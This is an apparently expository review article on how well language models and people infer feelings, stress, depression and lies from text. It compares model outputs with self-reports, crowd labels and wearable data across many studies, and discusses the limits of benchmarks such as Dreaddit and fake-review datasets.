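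The models scored a macro F1 of 0.40 against the authors' labels, while strangers who resembled the author scored 0.32 and other strangers scored 0.28. Cohen's kappa ranged from 0 to 0.45 depending on the emotion. The models found 50% of the emotions that authors had marked, compared with 29% and 24% for the two groups of strangers. For grief, sadness and curiosity, strangers who resembled the author did as well as the models or better. Telling the models the author's age, gender and race did not change their median F1 per post, which stayed at 0.40.

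The researchers combined labels by majority vote, which may have favoured the models. An emotion that only one of three strangers spotted was dropped. The models' labels matched one another more than the strangers' did, so voting would have removed fewer of the models' labels.

The study has three limitations as evidence about inferring feelings from text. The people who wrote the posts marked the emotions they had expressed, which may differ from what they felt at the time. Someone who posted a cheerful message on a miserable day could correctly mark "joy", so agreement with felt emotion could be lower than these figures. Images appeared in 56% of the posts, and both the strangers and the models saw them, so the figures don't measure inference from text alone. The models also date from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

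### Further tests against self-reports

In *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026) trained models on podcast recordings that listeners had rated for valence and activation (also called arousal). They then tested the models against speakers' ratings of themselves in two other collections. In MuSE, people spoke unscripted for about two minutes and rated their own state straight afterwards. In IEMOCAP, people acted out conversations and rated themselves after watching the recordings.

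The table shows the results for ModernBERT, which processed only the transcripts. The scores are concordance correlations, which, unlike ordinary correlations, are also lower when ratings are consistently too high or too low.

| Collection | Dimension | Agreement with observers | Agreement with speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSE | Valence | 0.64 | 0.31 |
| MuSE | Activation | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| IEMOCAP | Valence | 0.39 | 0.37 |
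| IEMOCAP | Activation | 0.38 | 0.35 |

On MuSE, the agreement between predicted and rated valence fell by half when the speakers' own ratings replaced the observers'. Speakers' ratings of their own activation were close to unpredictable, even from audio. One audio model's predictions had an agreement of 0.48 with observers' ratings but only 0.03 with speakers' ratings. This suggests that stress may be hard to recognise, because it differs from low spirits partly in how agitated a person is. The drop was much smaller on IEMOCAP, perhaps because people who watch themselves on a recording judge their emotions much as an observer would.

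In MuSE, the human observers' valence ratings, averaged over each monologue, agreed with the speakers' own ratings at 0.35. Several models came close, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, which scored 0.34 without special training. A model that copied the observers perfectly would also score 0.35, so imitating observers better would bring almost no further gain.

GPT-5, which is newer than any model in Li and colleagues' study, did better on written self-reports. Hryhoryeva and colleagues used it in a 2026 competition based on texts by American service workers, who had answered "How are you feeling?" with a short essay or a list of feeling words and rated their own valence and arousal. GPT-5's ratings correlated with theirs at 0.67 for valence and 0.55 for arousal, compared with 0.56 and 0.30 for a simple model built on BERT. The entry's correlations averaged 0.61, and it came first overall. Tee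 (2026), in *Khaleesiyali at SemEval-2026 Task 2*, combined a dictionary with RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, and averaged 0.55.

This setting was favourable because the workers were answering a direct question about their feelings, and nearly half of the training texts were lists of feeling words. The result for arousal also depended largely on people whose earlier texts and ratings were in the prompt. GPT-5 would probably do worse with a stranger's e-mail about a late report.

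The competition also asked for predictions of how each person's ratings would change by the next entry, and the text did not help. The organisers' baseline that used only the previous rating correlated with the actual change in valence at 0.62. Adding BERT's representation of the text lowered the correlation to 0.43. The previous rating is informative because someone at the top of the scale can only stay there or go down. Hryhoryeva and colleagues got their best forecasts (0.68 for both dimensions) from recent ratings and a few numbers learned for each person, without any text.

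Shu and colleagues set a stricter test by asking models for the exact emotion word a writer had used. They collected 33,679 Reddit posts in which the writer had named a feeling, for example after "I feel", and hid that word. The writers had used 251 different emotion words. Of the 14 models tested, GPT-4o was the best of the newer chat-style ones. It guessed the hidden word 31% of the time, or 36% after seeing four similar examples. RoBERTa, a much smaller model from 2019, guessed it 32% of the time, probably because it was originally trained to fill in missing words.

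Exact matching counts "furious" as wrong if the author wrote "angry", so the researchers also compared the words by which of eight basic emotions they suggest and whether they are positive or negative. GPT-4o matched the author's word on all of these in 39% of cases, or 44% when given examples. Some of the remaining errors were differences of intensity, such as "afraid" for "terrified". The best models also overused "anxious", "grateful" and "overwhelmed", while people more often wrote "scared", "happy" or "tired".

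### Easier and harder cases

Explicit statements are the easiest to label. In Li and colleagues' study, strangers and models agreed most closely with the people who wrote the posts when the posts contained "happy" or "thank you", or asked a direct question that showed confusion. Broad categories are easier to label than fine ones. The BERT model in *GoEmotions* scored 0.46 with 28 labels, 0.64 when Demszky and colleagues merged them into six basic emotions, and 0.69 when they kept only the general sentiment. Having fewer options also makes guessing easier, but people find many of the lost distinctions hard too. Raters agreed most about gratitude, admiration and amusement, and least about grief and nervousness.

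Accuracy also seems to be higher when people talk about something that matters to them. El-Tawil and colleagues had gpt-oss-20B rate the personal significance of each text from 1 to 5. In MuSE, agreement between the same model's valence ratings and the speakers' was 0.8 for the most significant monologues and 0.49 at the next level, but there was hardly any at the two lowest levels. The pattern in IEMOCAP was similar, with 0.7 at the highest level and about 0.25 at the lowest. These figures are uncertain because MuSE has only 273 monologues across the five levels, and the researchers checked only a tenth of the significance ratings for obvious errors. A model may also rate texts as more significant when their emotions are easier to recognise.

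Unstated feelings are much harder to identify. One writer in Li and colleagues' study posted "Introducing Toki!:) He's a ringneck dove." and marked love, excitement and optimism. The smiley suggests a positive feeling, but little in the words separates these three from pride or amusement. Other writers marked "neutral" for posts whose wording seemed emotional. Reddit comments were often hard to interpret because the strangers and models couldn't see the rest of the conversation.

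Short messages are hard to interpret partly because they also leave out context. More text helps only if it is about the feeling. In Shu and colleagues' test, GPT-4o did no better with whole posts averaging 1,353 words than with extracts averaging 353. The dictionaries failed on the strangers' video calls even with thousands of words to count.

Irony and politeness cause a different problem, because the literal meaning points to the wrong emotion. In *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented*, Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 480 items written by experts in English and Chinese. The models had to identify an openly expressed emotion in sixty items and a hidden one in another sixty. In one hidden-emotion item, Mary finds that her husband has been deleting his messages to an ex-girlfriend and says, "You guys are chatting so happily, do you want me to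 avoid it?" The experts' answer was dissatisfaction or anger. The models had to choose from 62 emotions and match the experts' label exactly. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for three of the models.

| Model | Open, English | Hidden, English | Open, Chinese | Hidden, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 60 | 32 | 67 | 58 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60 | 38 | 67 | 57 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57 | 33 | 67 | 48 |

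All nine models did worse on hidden emotions in both languages. They often mistook restrained resistance for hurt. For instance, when a junior employee answered vague criticism with "So do you have any specific suggestions?", most models chose "grievance" where the experts had chosen aversion or dissatisfaction. The drop was larger in English, perhaps partly because the researchers selected the 62 emotions with Chinese expression in mind. Newer models have replaced all three in the table and may have narrowed the gap. The characters are invented, so even a perfect score would show only that a model agreed with expert readers, not with anyone who had felt the emotion. Models would probably do even worse with people who deliberately mask their feelings.

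Mixed feelings add to the difficulty. Li and colleagues found that strangers and models struggled with posts such as those where frustration lay beneath gratitude. A system that must return a single label will leave out one of the two emotions even if it detects both.

How well a model responds to someone in distress is also weak evidence of how well it recognises what they feel. Lv and colleagues compared models' replies to people in distress, and GPT-5 came last in Chinese and eighth in English, although it had the second-highest average in both languages on the recognition and reasoning items. It tended to acknowledge the feeling briefly and then list solutions. Kimi K2 gave the best-rated English replies but scored seven percentage points lower than GPT-5 on those items.

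### Errors in self-reports

Self-reports may be unreliable, so in all these comparisons a model that disagrees with the writer might be right. Munin and colleagues note that people looking back over a long period give too much weight to its most intense moment and its end when they rate it, while asking them repeatedly can dampen their ratings. They suggest this as one explanation for the near-zero correlations in the half-hour video calls. Li and colleagues found that some writers' labels looked spurious, but kept them because nobody can check a feeling from outside.

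Shu and colleagues pursued the objection further with 213 posts for which GPT-4o's word and the writer's own word suggested different basic emotions. They asked three specialists in emotion to choose between the words without revealing which was which. By majority vote, the specialists preferred the model's word for 97 posts and the writer's for 89, accepted both for 5, and had no majority for 22. They were unanimous on only 36% of the posts. GPT-4o's wrong answers were therefore usually plausible, but the posts' writers may still have named their feelings correctly, because the specialists could judge only which word suited the text.

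Random error in self-reports can explain some of the gap between models and writers, but probably not most of it. With such error, the observed correlation equals the true one multiplied by the square root of the reports' reliability, which is the share of their variation that reflects real differences in feeling. For a system that read feelings perfectly to score only 0.35, the reliability would have to be 0.35², or about 0.12, so nearly nine tenths of the variation in the reports would be noise. The service workers' ratings were more reliable than that, because GPT-5's correlation of 0.67 with them requires a reliability of at least 0.45.

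Errors in self-reported ratings that aren't random can make a system look more accurate than it is. A worker who wants to seem content can write a cheerful essay and then choose a cheerful rating. A model that predicts that rating from the essay will be scored as accurate even though both are misleading.

A company that wants to know whether its e-mails sound rude to customers should use readers' labels, because it wants to predict readers' impressions rather than the writer's feelings. Tone can be misleading, though, as a measure of the writer's mood. *GenAI-DBT* (2026), a small randomised trial of a chatbot that teaches mindfulness, measured both. The language of its users became more positive than that of people using a general chatbot, but the difference in how the two groups rated their own mood was not statistically significant. The text alone would have looked like evidence that the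 chatbot made people feel better. However, the trial measured mood on a coarse emoji scale, which may have missed a real improvement.

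## Inferring stress and depression from what people write over time

Stress is harder to check than joy or anger because researchers use the word for three different things. *The Chinese version of the Perceived Stress Questionnaire* distinguishes between recording demanding events, asking people how strained they feel, and measuring the body's response, for example through heart rate or the hormone cortisol. An employee with an overdue report has a demanding event to deal with, but may or may not feel strained or have a raised heart rate.

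Text can describe a stressful event, as in "The client has called four times about the report", or a feeling of stress, as in "I can't cope with this". Heart rate and cortisol can't be measured directly from text, although a writer may mention a pounding heart or an upset stomach. The reply "Fine. You'll have it tonight" describes neither a stressful event nor a feeling, so a system that infers stress from it is relying on tone or on what it already knows about the deadline.

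Depression is an illness in which low mood or loss of interest lasts for weeks. Researchers measure it with symptom questionnaires or clinical interviews. A single message can express misery, but it can't show how long the misery has lasted unless the writer says how long.

### How weakly the three measures agree

A demanding event doesn't always cause stress. According to *A Framework for Examining Social Stress and Susceptibility to Air Pollution*, people generally have no stress response to an event they see as harmless or beneficial.

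Reported stress in daily life is also only loosely linked to the body's response. Weber, Angerer and Apolinário-Hagen (2022), in *Physiological reactions to acute stressors and subjective stress during daily life*, reviewed 104 studies that measured both repeatedly. Reported stress went with higher cortisol in 11 of 25 analyses and with a faster heart rate in 9 of 17. Small studies miss weak effects, so these counts can understate a real link, but a strong link would have appeared more often.

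Laboratory results are similar. In the Trier Social Stress Test, people give a speech and do mental arithmetic in front of others, which reliably raises both felt stress and bodily signs of it. But *Coping with Stress in Athletes* (2026) cites a review in which only about a quarter of studies found a significant correlation between how much people's cortisol rose and how stressed they felt.

*Associations Between Ecological Momentary Assessment and Passive Sensor Data* (Siepe, Tutunji and colleagues, 2025) compared how stressed 730 students felt with the stress scores from their smartwatches. Four times a day for 85 days, the students rated the statement "I feel stressed right now" from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("very much"). The watch computed a score from 0 to 100 based on heart rate, heart rate variability and movement. When a student's rating rose by one point, the watch's score rose by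 an average of only 0.49, so going from 1 to 7 would add about three points. The standardised association was 0.026. It also varied so much between students that, based on the model's estimates, it would be negative for roughly a third of them.

The watch may still measure a real bodily response to stress. In a laboratory study of 60 people, *Assessing Stress Level Scores Against Wearables-Driven Physiological Measurements*, the same type of watch distinguished mentally stressful tasks from rest. But bodily signs also have other causes, such as excitement, and they can be delayed. Cortisol, for example, peaks 20 to 40 minutes after a stressful event. The students' average rating was also only 2.4, which left little variation to detect. These findings don't make the watch a substitute for asking people how they feel. A system that infers stress from text therefore needs to specify which kind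 of stress it infers, because accuracy on one kind is little evidence of accuracy on the others.

### Dreaddit and what a score on it means

Some developers of stress datasets collected tweets with stress hashtags or phrases such as "I feel stressed". A system trained on these tweets mainly learns to recognise people who name the feeling. Other developers gave social media users a questionnaire, which measures a person's chronic stress but doesn't show which passages express it.

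*Dreaddit* (Turcan and McKeown, 2019) introduced a dataset of Reddit passages labelled for stress by crowd workers, which is still a common benchmark. Turcan and McKeown cut posts from ten forums about abuse, relationships, anxiety, post-traumatic stress and financial need into five-sentence passages. At least five workers labelled each passage "Stress", "Not Stress" or "Can't Tell", and the majority vote became its label. Turcan and McKeown told workers to judge whether the author was expressing stress and a negative attitude towards it, not whether the situation itself seemed stressful.

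The result was 3,553 labelled passages, 52.3% of them labelled as stressed. The workers agreed unanimously on only 39%, and Fleiss's kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa for more than two raters, was 0.47. These are third-party labels, since nobody asked the people who wrote the posts how they felt.

The best model, a version of BERT, reached an F1 of 0.81. A program that answered "stress" every time would score 0.68, so BERT's score is less impressive than it looks. BERT missed 48 of the 369 stressed test passages and wrongly flagged 106 of the 346 others, a false positive rate of 31%. Both BERT and a simpler model wrongly flagged a passage about a close friend's nightmares after an accident. The friend was clearly suffering, but 60% of the workers judged that the writer was not expressing stress.

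Much of the task depended on vocabulary. First-person singular pronouns made up 9.8% of the words in stressed passages and 6.5% in the rest, and negative emotion words were twice as common in stressed passages. These cues also varied by subject, with negative emotion words making up only 1.5% of the words in the financial forums, compared with 3.4% in the anxiety forums. A system that relies on such words could easily fail to detect stress in someone who calmly lists unpaid bills and an eviction date.

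A high score on Dreaddit means that a system's stress labels usually match those most crowd workers chose for short passages from forums where people discuss their troubles. The score is not evidence that the system can pick out a stressed employee from work emails, which contain far fewer open accounts of distress.

### Prompting models with theories of emotion

Belay, Ameer and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Emotion and Mental Health Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used Dreaddit to test whether psychological theory could improve a model's judgement. They compared three prompts:

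- The ordinary prompt asks the model to think step by step.
- The two-factor prompt follows Schachter and Singer's theory that emotion is bodily arousal plus an interpretation of it. The model first estimates how aroused the writer is and whether the feeling is positive or negative, then looks for a cause such as a threat or a loss.
- The appraisal prompt follows the theory that emotion depends on how a person evaluates an event. The model considers whether the event matters to the writer's goals, whether it helps or harms them, who caused it and whether the writer can change it.

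The table shows the percentage of correct answers. Depression severity had four levels, from minimal to severe. The last column gives each model's lowest and highest results across the three prompts.

| Model | Stress, ordinary | Stress, two-factor | Stress, appraisal | Depression severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 67.2 | 77.3 | 72.1 | 37.1–38.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75.9 | 80.7 | 76.0 | 35.6–37.6 |
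| Mistral-123B | 60.9 | 74.5 | 72.8 | 37.2–40.0 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 74.4 | 79.6 | 76.4 | 36.6–41.3 |
| GPT-5-mini | 62.5 | 75.5 | 73.6 | 37.0–39.4 |

The two-factor prompt gave the best stress results with all five models, but the theory behind it may not explain all of the improvement. With ordinary prompting, Gemma's macro F1 was 4.1 points below its accuracy. On a dataset split about evenly between two answers, a gap like this arises when a model gives one answer too often. With the two-factor prompt, the gap was 0.8 points, so some of the improvement probably came from correcting this bias.

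Even with these gains, the models were not much more accurate than the 2019 BERT model, which classified 78.5% of its test passages correctly, although the test samples were not identical. BERT had the advantage of training on Dreaddit's own labels. But when annotators disagree this often, their disagreement also limits how well any system can match their labels, and larger models may face the same limit.

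The depression scores are much lower, partly because there are four levels to choose from. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time, and answering "mild" when the label is "minimal" is scored as wrong, just as "severe" would be. The posts may also contain too little information to support their labels. People assigned the labels by applying clinical standards to Reddit posts. One example labelled "severe" consists of a writer asking whether to tell someone, quit or talk to a woman about what she did, with no mention of symptoms. A clinician would want to know about sleep, appetite and how long any low mood had lasted before judging severity.

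### Who is stressed, and when

Dreaddit's passages come from nearly 3,000 different posts, so the benchmark can't be used to test whether a system can detect a change in one person. A system can be good at judging whether an employee is more stressed than colleagues but bad at judging whether that employee is more stressed than usual, or the reverse. For example, someone who always writes bluntly may look stressed compared with colleagues without being under unusual strain.

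Siepe and colleagues separated the two statistically. Leaving out terms for the time of day and for individual differences, their model was:

y = β₀ + β₁(x − x̄) + β₂x̄

Here y is the watch's score at one moment, x is the student's stress rating at that moment, and x̄ is the same student's average rating. β₁ measures how the score differs when a student feels more stressed than usual. β₂ measures how it differs between students who feel more stressed on average and those who feel less. An analysis that used x alone would mix the two.

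The same subtraction works for text. Suppose a system gives each of an employee's messages a stress score from 0 to 100 and averages the scores by week. (The numbers are invented.)

| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 16 | 24 | 20 | 14 | 26 | 20 | 34 |

An alarm set at 50 for everybody would never go off for this employee, but it would go off every week for a blunt colleague who averages 60. Week 7 stands out when compared with the employee's own average of 20 over the first six weeks. It is 14 points higher, which is about three times the standard deviation of those weeks (4.6), a measure of their usual spread. By the same kind of comparison, another 60 from the colleague would be normal.

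Six weeks is a short record, so the baseline is uncertain too. If the scores vary randomly around a steady average and follow a bell curve, an ordinary seventh week has a 95% chance of falling between about 7 and 33. The score of 34 is only just above this range. About one ordinary week in 40 would also score above the range by chance, so a system that checked every week would raise roughly one false alarm a year for each employee.

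A personal baseline can also mislead because the score may have risen only because the employee spent the week answering angry customers and quoting their complaints. And if the employee was already overworked during the six weeks used to set the baseline, the system will treat overwork as normal. Asking the employee from time to time how stressed they are would help with both problems.

The more a person's wording varies from one text to the next, the more texts a baseline needs. *Natural emotion vocabularies as windows on distress and well-being* (Vine, Boyd and Pennebaker, 2020) measured the variety of emotion words in students' stream-of-consciousness essays. For negative words, the correlation between one occasion and another was only 0.18. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the average of k texts has a reliability of kr / (1 + (k − 1)r), where r is the correlation between single texts.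 With r at 0.18, it takes about 18 essays to reach 0.8, a common standard. Other measures may be more consistent, but two or three messages are unlikely to show what is normal for someone.

Shimgekar, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *MEM-STRESS*, gave a stress-support chatbot a personal baseline for each participant. Participants wore a ring that recorded sleep, heart rate and activity. Before each conversation, the software compared the previous day's figures with the average of all the participant's earlier days. It then described the differences in plain language, treating changes under 5% as stable. The researchers chose this design because group norms often describe individuals poorly and stress detectors do not generalise well from one person to another. The chatbot's instructions gave priority to the participant's account when it conflicted with the ring's data.

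In a four-week study of 60 adults, perceived stress fell by 14.2% among those who used this chatbot and by 3.6% among those whose chatbot remembered only conversations. The difference was not statistically significant, and the researchers did not randomly assign people to the groups. They also did not test how accurately the system inferred stress, so the study is better evidence that personal baselines are workable than that they are accurate.

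### Text compared with self-reports and wearables

Wording is usually only weakly linked to self-reported distress, as it is to other self-reported feelings. In Vine and colleagues' study, students who felt worse before writing used a wider range of negative emotion words, but the correlation was 0.19. The correlation with symptoms of depression was 0.11, and it disappeared once the researchers accounted for the essay's overall tone and the writer's general vocabulary.

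Nook (2023), in *The Promise of Affective Language for Identifying and Intervening on Psychopathology*, reviews mixed results for emotional tone more generally. In one study, the tone of text messages tracked symptoms of anxiety and depression, while in another, the tone of Facebook posts was unrelated to how the writers said they felt. Nook suggests that the setting matters, since friends can enjoy criticizing a bad film together. The subject also matters, as *Depressive Symptoms Are Associated with Linguistic Features* (2026) found the association in young adults' stories about negative events in their lives but not in those about positive ones. It also cautions that a gloomy tone may reflect anxiety or a generally anxious temperament instead of depression.

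In *Predicting Psychological Well-Being from Spontaneous Speech using LLMs*, Loweimi, de la Fuente Garcia and Luz (2026) tested whether language models could tell which people were doing better than others. During a COVID-19 lockdown, 111 people in Scotland had described a typical day in recordings of up to two minutes and filled in a well-being questionnaire that covered areas such as purpose in life and relations with others. Twelve models read the transcripts and estimated each person's questionnaire score.

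The highest statistically significant correlation was 0.444, from Llama-3.3-70B. With so few people, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.28 to 0.58. All twelve models also underestimated well-being on average. Llama-3.3-70B's estimates ranked people moderately well, but their mean was 78, compared with 92 on the questionnaire, so they would have made many people seem worse off than they reported.

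Short transcripts are a likely cause of error, since 40% of the recordings contained fewer than 100 words. Loweimi and colleagues also got a correlation of 0.8 by leaving out the 20 to 25% of speakers whose scores the model had predicted worst, and they present this figure as what the models could achieve with enough information. Leaving out those speakers raises the correlation whatever caused the errors, and nobody could do it without knowing the true scores. Comparing long transcripts with short ones would have been a better test of whether length matters.

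Harry, Hidalgo and colleagues (2026), in *A Formative Study of Brief Affective Text*, looked instead at changes within each person. For an academic year, they followed 458 university students who wore Oura rings, which track sleep and activity. The students reported what had concerned them most in the past two weeks, about eight times each. The median answer was three words long, and "upcoming test" was typical. The researchers analysed the answers with a dictionary and two language models related to BERT, and compared them with nine measures of sleep and physical activity.

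Students tended to be less active than usual when their answers were mainly about academic worries. When their language suggested emotional exhaustion, they tended to sleep worse and have lower heart rate variability, which often accompanies stress. But the researchers tested many combinations of language features and outcomes, so some would look significant by chance. After they corrected for this, the associations with emotional language were no longer significant. The evidence therefore doesn't fully support the paper's claim that the useful signal is emotional tone rather than topic.

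Even a firm result would not have shown how stressed the students felt, because the rings measured only sleep, movement and heart activity. The question covered only worries, so the answers could not show when a student had a good fortnight. It is remarkable that three words showed any pattern. Longer answers, each paired with the student's own stress rating, would show much more directly whether text can track one person's stress.

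### Differences between groups and languages

Cues that work for one group may fail for another. First-person singular pronouns and negative emotion words are among the best-known signs of depression in English text. Rai, Stade and colleagues (2024), in *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race*, tested such signs in the Facebook posts of Black and White Americans. Frequent use of "I" was associated with depression among White participants but not among Black participants.

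The researchers also trained models to predict how depressed people were from their posts. Wang (2024), in *Large language models for depression prediction*, reproduces the correlations between predicted and measured depression. These are the results for models that used words, short phrases, dictionary categories and topics:

| Model trained on posts by | Tested on White users | Tested on Black users |
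|---|---|---|
| White users | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Black users | 0.20 | 0.13 |

The model trained on White users explained about 15% of the variation in depression among White users and less than 2% among Black users. Training on Black users' posts didn't solve the problem, and the resulting model even did better on White users than on Black users. Domain shift, a difference between the data a system learned from and the data it is later used on, therefore doesn't account for the gap. This suggests that the Black participants' posts contained fewer usable signs of depression, not just different ones.

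Rai told Penn Today, the University of Pennsylvania's news site, that models might need more data to learn the patterns among Black people, or that stigma might keep Black users from showing signs of depression on social media. De Freitas (2024), in *Do “Black individuals” really display no linguistic markers of depression?*, argues for an explanation like the second, that people who face prejudice have extra reason to discuss mental illness in private rather than in public Facebook posts. If De Freitas is right, collecting more public posts will help little, while private messages or conversations with a chatbot might contain clearer signs. The correlations above can't show which explanation is right, because they all come from Facebook.

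Such cues can still be informative about whole areas. *Language use on Twitter reflects social structure and social disparities* (Mayor and Bietti, 2023) analysed about 30 million tweets from 1,069 US counties. Words associated with depression were more common in poorer counties and those with larger ethnic minority populations, and were related to later health outcomes. This is compatible with Rai and colleagues' finding, because averages over many people hide errors about individuals.

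There is less evidence for languages other than English. Belay and colleagues tested stress and depression only in English, but they tested recognition of six basic emotions in 11 languages. With the appraisal prompt, GPT-5-mini's F1 ranged from 46% in Algerian Arabic and 49% in Amharic to 86% in Russian. English scored only 55%, so the amount of training text can't explain all the differences. The texts and labels were probably harder in some languages than in others. All the prompts were in English, which may have put other languages at a disadvantage.

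Some cues also depend on grammar. Spanish speakers usually drop the word for "I" because the verb ending already indicates it, so a count of first-person pronouns that works in English would miss most of their self-references. People who feel better after rethinking a distressing situation tend to use "I" and the present tense less, but Nook notes that the main studies involved English speakers in Western countries and that we don't yet know whether the pattern holds in other languages and cultures.

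## Detecting lies and concealment in text

Most of the people in the studies above had little reason to mislead their readers, but liars try to. Suppose the employee with the overdue report hasn't opened the file. Writing "I drafted the first half on Tuesday" would be fabrication, a false statement of fact. Writing "Fine. You'll have it tonight" would conceal the unopened file without stating anything false about it. Researchers have mostly studied fabrication, where there is a false statement to examine.

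### Why a lie might read differently

Research on detecting lies in text usually starts from the Undeutsch hypothesis, which holds that people describe events they have lived through differently from events they have made up. In *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026) suggest this may be because real events come with perceptual and contextual detail that imagined ones lack. An employee who really worked on Tuesday may mention that a fire alarm interrupted them, whereas someone lying about it would have to invent such a detail.

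Liars may also avoid details that other people can check, such as a colleague's name or the time of a call. According to the verifiability approach, summarised in *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (Markowitz and Levine, 2026), honest people include such details because they want others to confirm their account. Liars want to be believed without being caught, so they prefer details that nobody can verify.

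Lying may also take more mental effort, because the liar has to invent a story and keep it consistent. That effort could show in hesitation or a less detailed account. But Miah, Anika and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hidden in Plain Sight* that liars often rehearse or simplify their stories, which removes much of the effort.

Finally, liars may distance themselves from the events they describe, for example by using "I" less often. The depression studies also counted that word, and its frequency varies with the topic and the writer's habits, so a low count has several possible explanations.

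All these traces are faint. Loconte, Festor and colleagues (2026), in *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection*, express the strength of a cue as the accuracy it would give on equal numbers of lies and truths:

accuracy = Φ(g/2)

The effect size g is the average difference between lies and truths on a cue, in standard deviations, and Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z. If the scores for truths and lies form two bell curves with centres g apart, the best cut-off is halfway between them, and Φ(g/2) is the share of statements on the correct side. Earlier research with word-counting dictionaries found a g of 0.26, which gives an accuracy of 55.2%. Verifiable details had a g of 0.49, which gives 59.7%. A cue would need a g of about 1.35 to reach 75%.

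Classifiers therefore combine many weak cues. They train on statements that researchers know or believe to be true or false, and learn which combination of word frequencies, embeddings or theory-based measures best separates the two. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple case in which researchers used the proportion of distinct names, places and times in hotel reviews as a proxy for verifiable details. This measure distinguished genuine from fake reviews with an AUC of 0.67 for positive reviews and 0.65 for negative ones.

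A classifier has no concept of lying. It learns whatever separates the two groups of texts, which may have nothing to do with deception.

### How well people detect lies

According to research that Miah and colleagues cite, unaided people correctly distinguish lies from truth about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Professional experience adds little. In one study of interview transcripts, lay judges were right 54.7% of the time and experts 59.4%, while the best classifier reached 77.3%.

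People are poor at detecting lies partly because the cues are weak. In Brunswik's lens model, these cues have low ecological validity, so even a judge who weighs them perfectly will often be wrong. People also tend to rely on non-verbal behaviour, which is among the least informative evidence of lying. Structured methods, such as scoring a statement for specific kinds of detail, raise human accuracy to around 70%, but someone has to score every statement by hand.

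People also show truth bias, a tendency to call statements true more often than false, and they judge truths more accurately than lies. The communication researcher Timothy Levine explains this with truth-default theory. In his account, most communication is honest and a small number of prolific liars tell many of the lies, so people assume honesty until something makes them suspicious, such as an inconsistency or a warning from someone else. This assumption works well in ordinary life but badly in experiments where half the statements are lies.

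### Twenty-five years of lie classifiers

For their 2026 meta-analysis, Loconte and colleagues searched for studies through the end of 2025 and found 289 reports describing 6,136 classification models. They pooled the 3,653 models with enough published information, which researchers had tested on 97 datasets. The average accuracy was 74.4% (95% confidence interval 71.2% to 77.4%), adjusted to a balanced dataset in which half the statements are lies.

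When 90% of the statements belonged to one class, the models averaged 83.6% accuracy, less than the 90% they would have scored by always guessing that class.

The table shows how the choices that researchers made went with accuracy, in percentage points, after statistical adjustment for their other choices.

| Choice | Compared with | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | Word categories and other simple text measures | +1.5 |
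| Transformer models such as BERT, usually fine-tuned | Simple statistical models | +3.5 |
| Large language models, mostly prompted | Simple statistical models | −1.2 |
| People told to lie, but no check on what they wrote | Statements that researchers could verify | +5.7 |
| Online experiments | Offline experiments | +18.5 |
| Testing on a different dataset | Cross-validation within one dataset | −4.7 |

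Simple statistical models, such as logistic regression, compute a weighted sum of text measures, much as a linear probe does. Surprisingly, prompted language models did slightly worse than these simple models, even though they encode far more information about people and events. However, only 12 reports in the pooled analysis tested prompted models, and the review's examples include Llama 2 and FLAN-T5, which are now very old. Fine-tuning, which means further training on labelled examples of the task, seems to have mattered more than model size.

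The quality of the labels is a bigger concern. Only 12.46% of the reports used statements that researchers could verify, such as descriptions of a video or of a staged crime that participants took part in. In another 38.06%, researchers told some people to lie and others to be truthful, then trusted them to comply. But people draw on real memories when they lie, and may include false details in accounts they believe to be true. In 25.95%, researchers inferred who was lying from other evidence, sometimes from readers' impressions. Since people detect lies only slightly better than chance, a classifier trained on their impressions mostly learns what sounds dishonest to them.

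The statistical model used for these adjustments predicted an accuracy of 12.8% for the least reliable labels, far worse than guessing. Loconte and colleagues warn against taking this figure literally. Nearly all those labels came from naturally occurring online data, so the analysis can't separate the effect of label reliability from the effect of the data source. The same problem may affect other rows of the table to a lesser degree.

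Researchers tested only 23.96% of the models on independent data. Accuracy fell by an average of 4.7 points on that data, but in some studies it fell to chance when a classifier trained on one subject, such as lies about opinions, was tested on another, such as lies about intentions. An employer would face this problem if they used a system trained on fake reviews to judge whether someone means to resign.

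### How fake reviews inflate the results

Fake reviews were the subject of 41.52% of the reports, and about a quarter of all reports used the same collection of hotel reviews, Deceptive Opinion Spam. Its genuine reviews came mainly from the travel site TripAdvisor, while its fakes came from people paid small fees through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. These paid writers may never have seen the hotel, and they will differ from real guests in many ways besides honesty. A classifier can therefore score well by recognising where a review came from.

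Soldner, Kleinberg and Johnson (2021), in *Confounds and Overestimations in Fake Review Detection*, measured how much confounds matter. They asked 1,169 people, recruited through one platform, to review smartphones. Some owners reviewed their phones honestly, while others wrote the opposite of their real opinion. People who didn't own the phones wrote fake reviews of them. The researchers also collected verified-purchase reviews from Amazon, matched as far as possible by phone and star rating, and trained the same type of classifier on different combinations of these reviews.

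| How the true and false reviews differed | Accuracy, positive reviews | Accuracy, negative reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Only in honesty | 60% | 70% |
| In honesty and ownership of the phone | 66% | 74% |
| In honesty and source | 87% | 84% |
| In honesty, ownership and source | 88% | 88% |

When the reviews differed only in honesty, the classifier was right 60 to 70% of the time. When they also differed in source, with some written by people recruited for the study and others by Amazon customers, it was right more than 84% of the time. It did almost as well when all the reviews were honest and differed only in source, which suggests that it barely relied on signs of honesty when the reviews differed in both ways. The recruited people used more commas and wrote "smartphone" more often, whereas Amazon customers seemed to write more about delivery and customer service.

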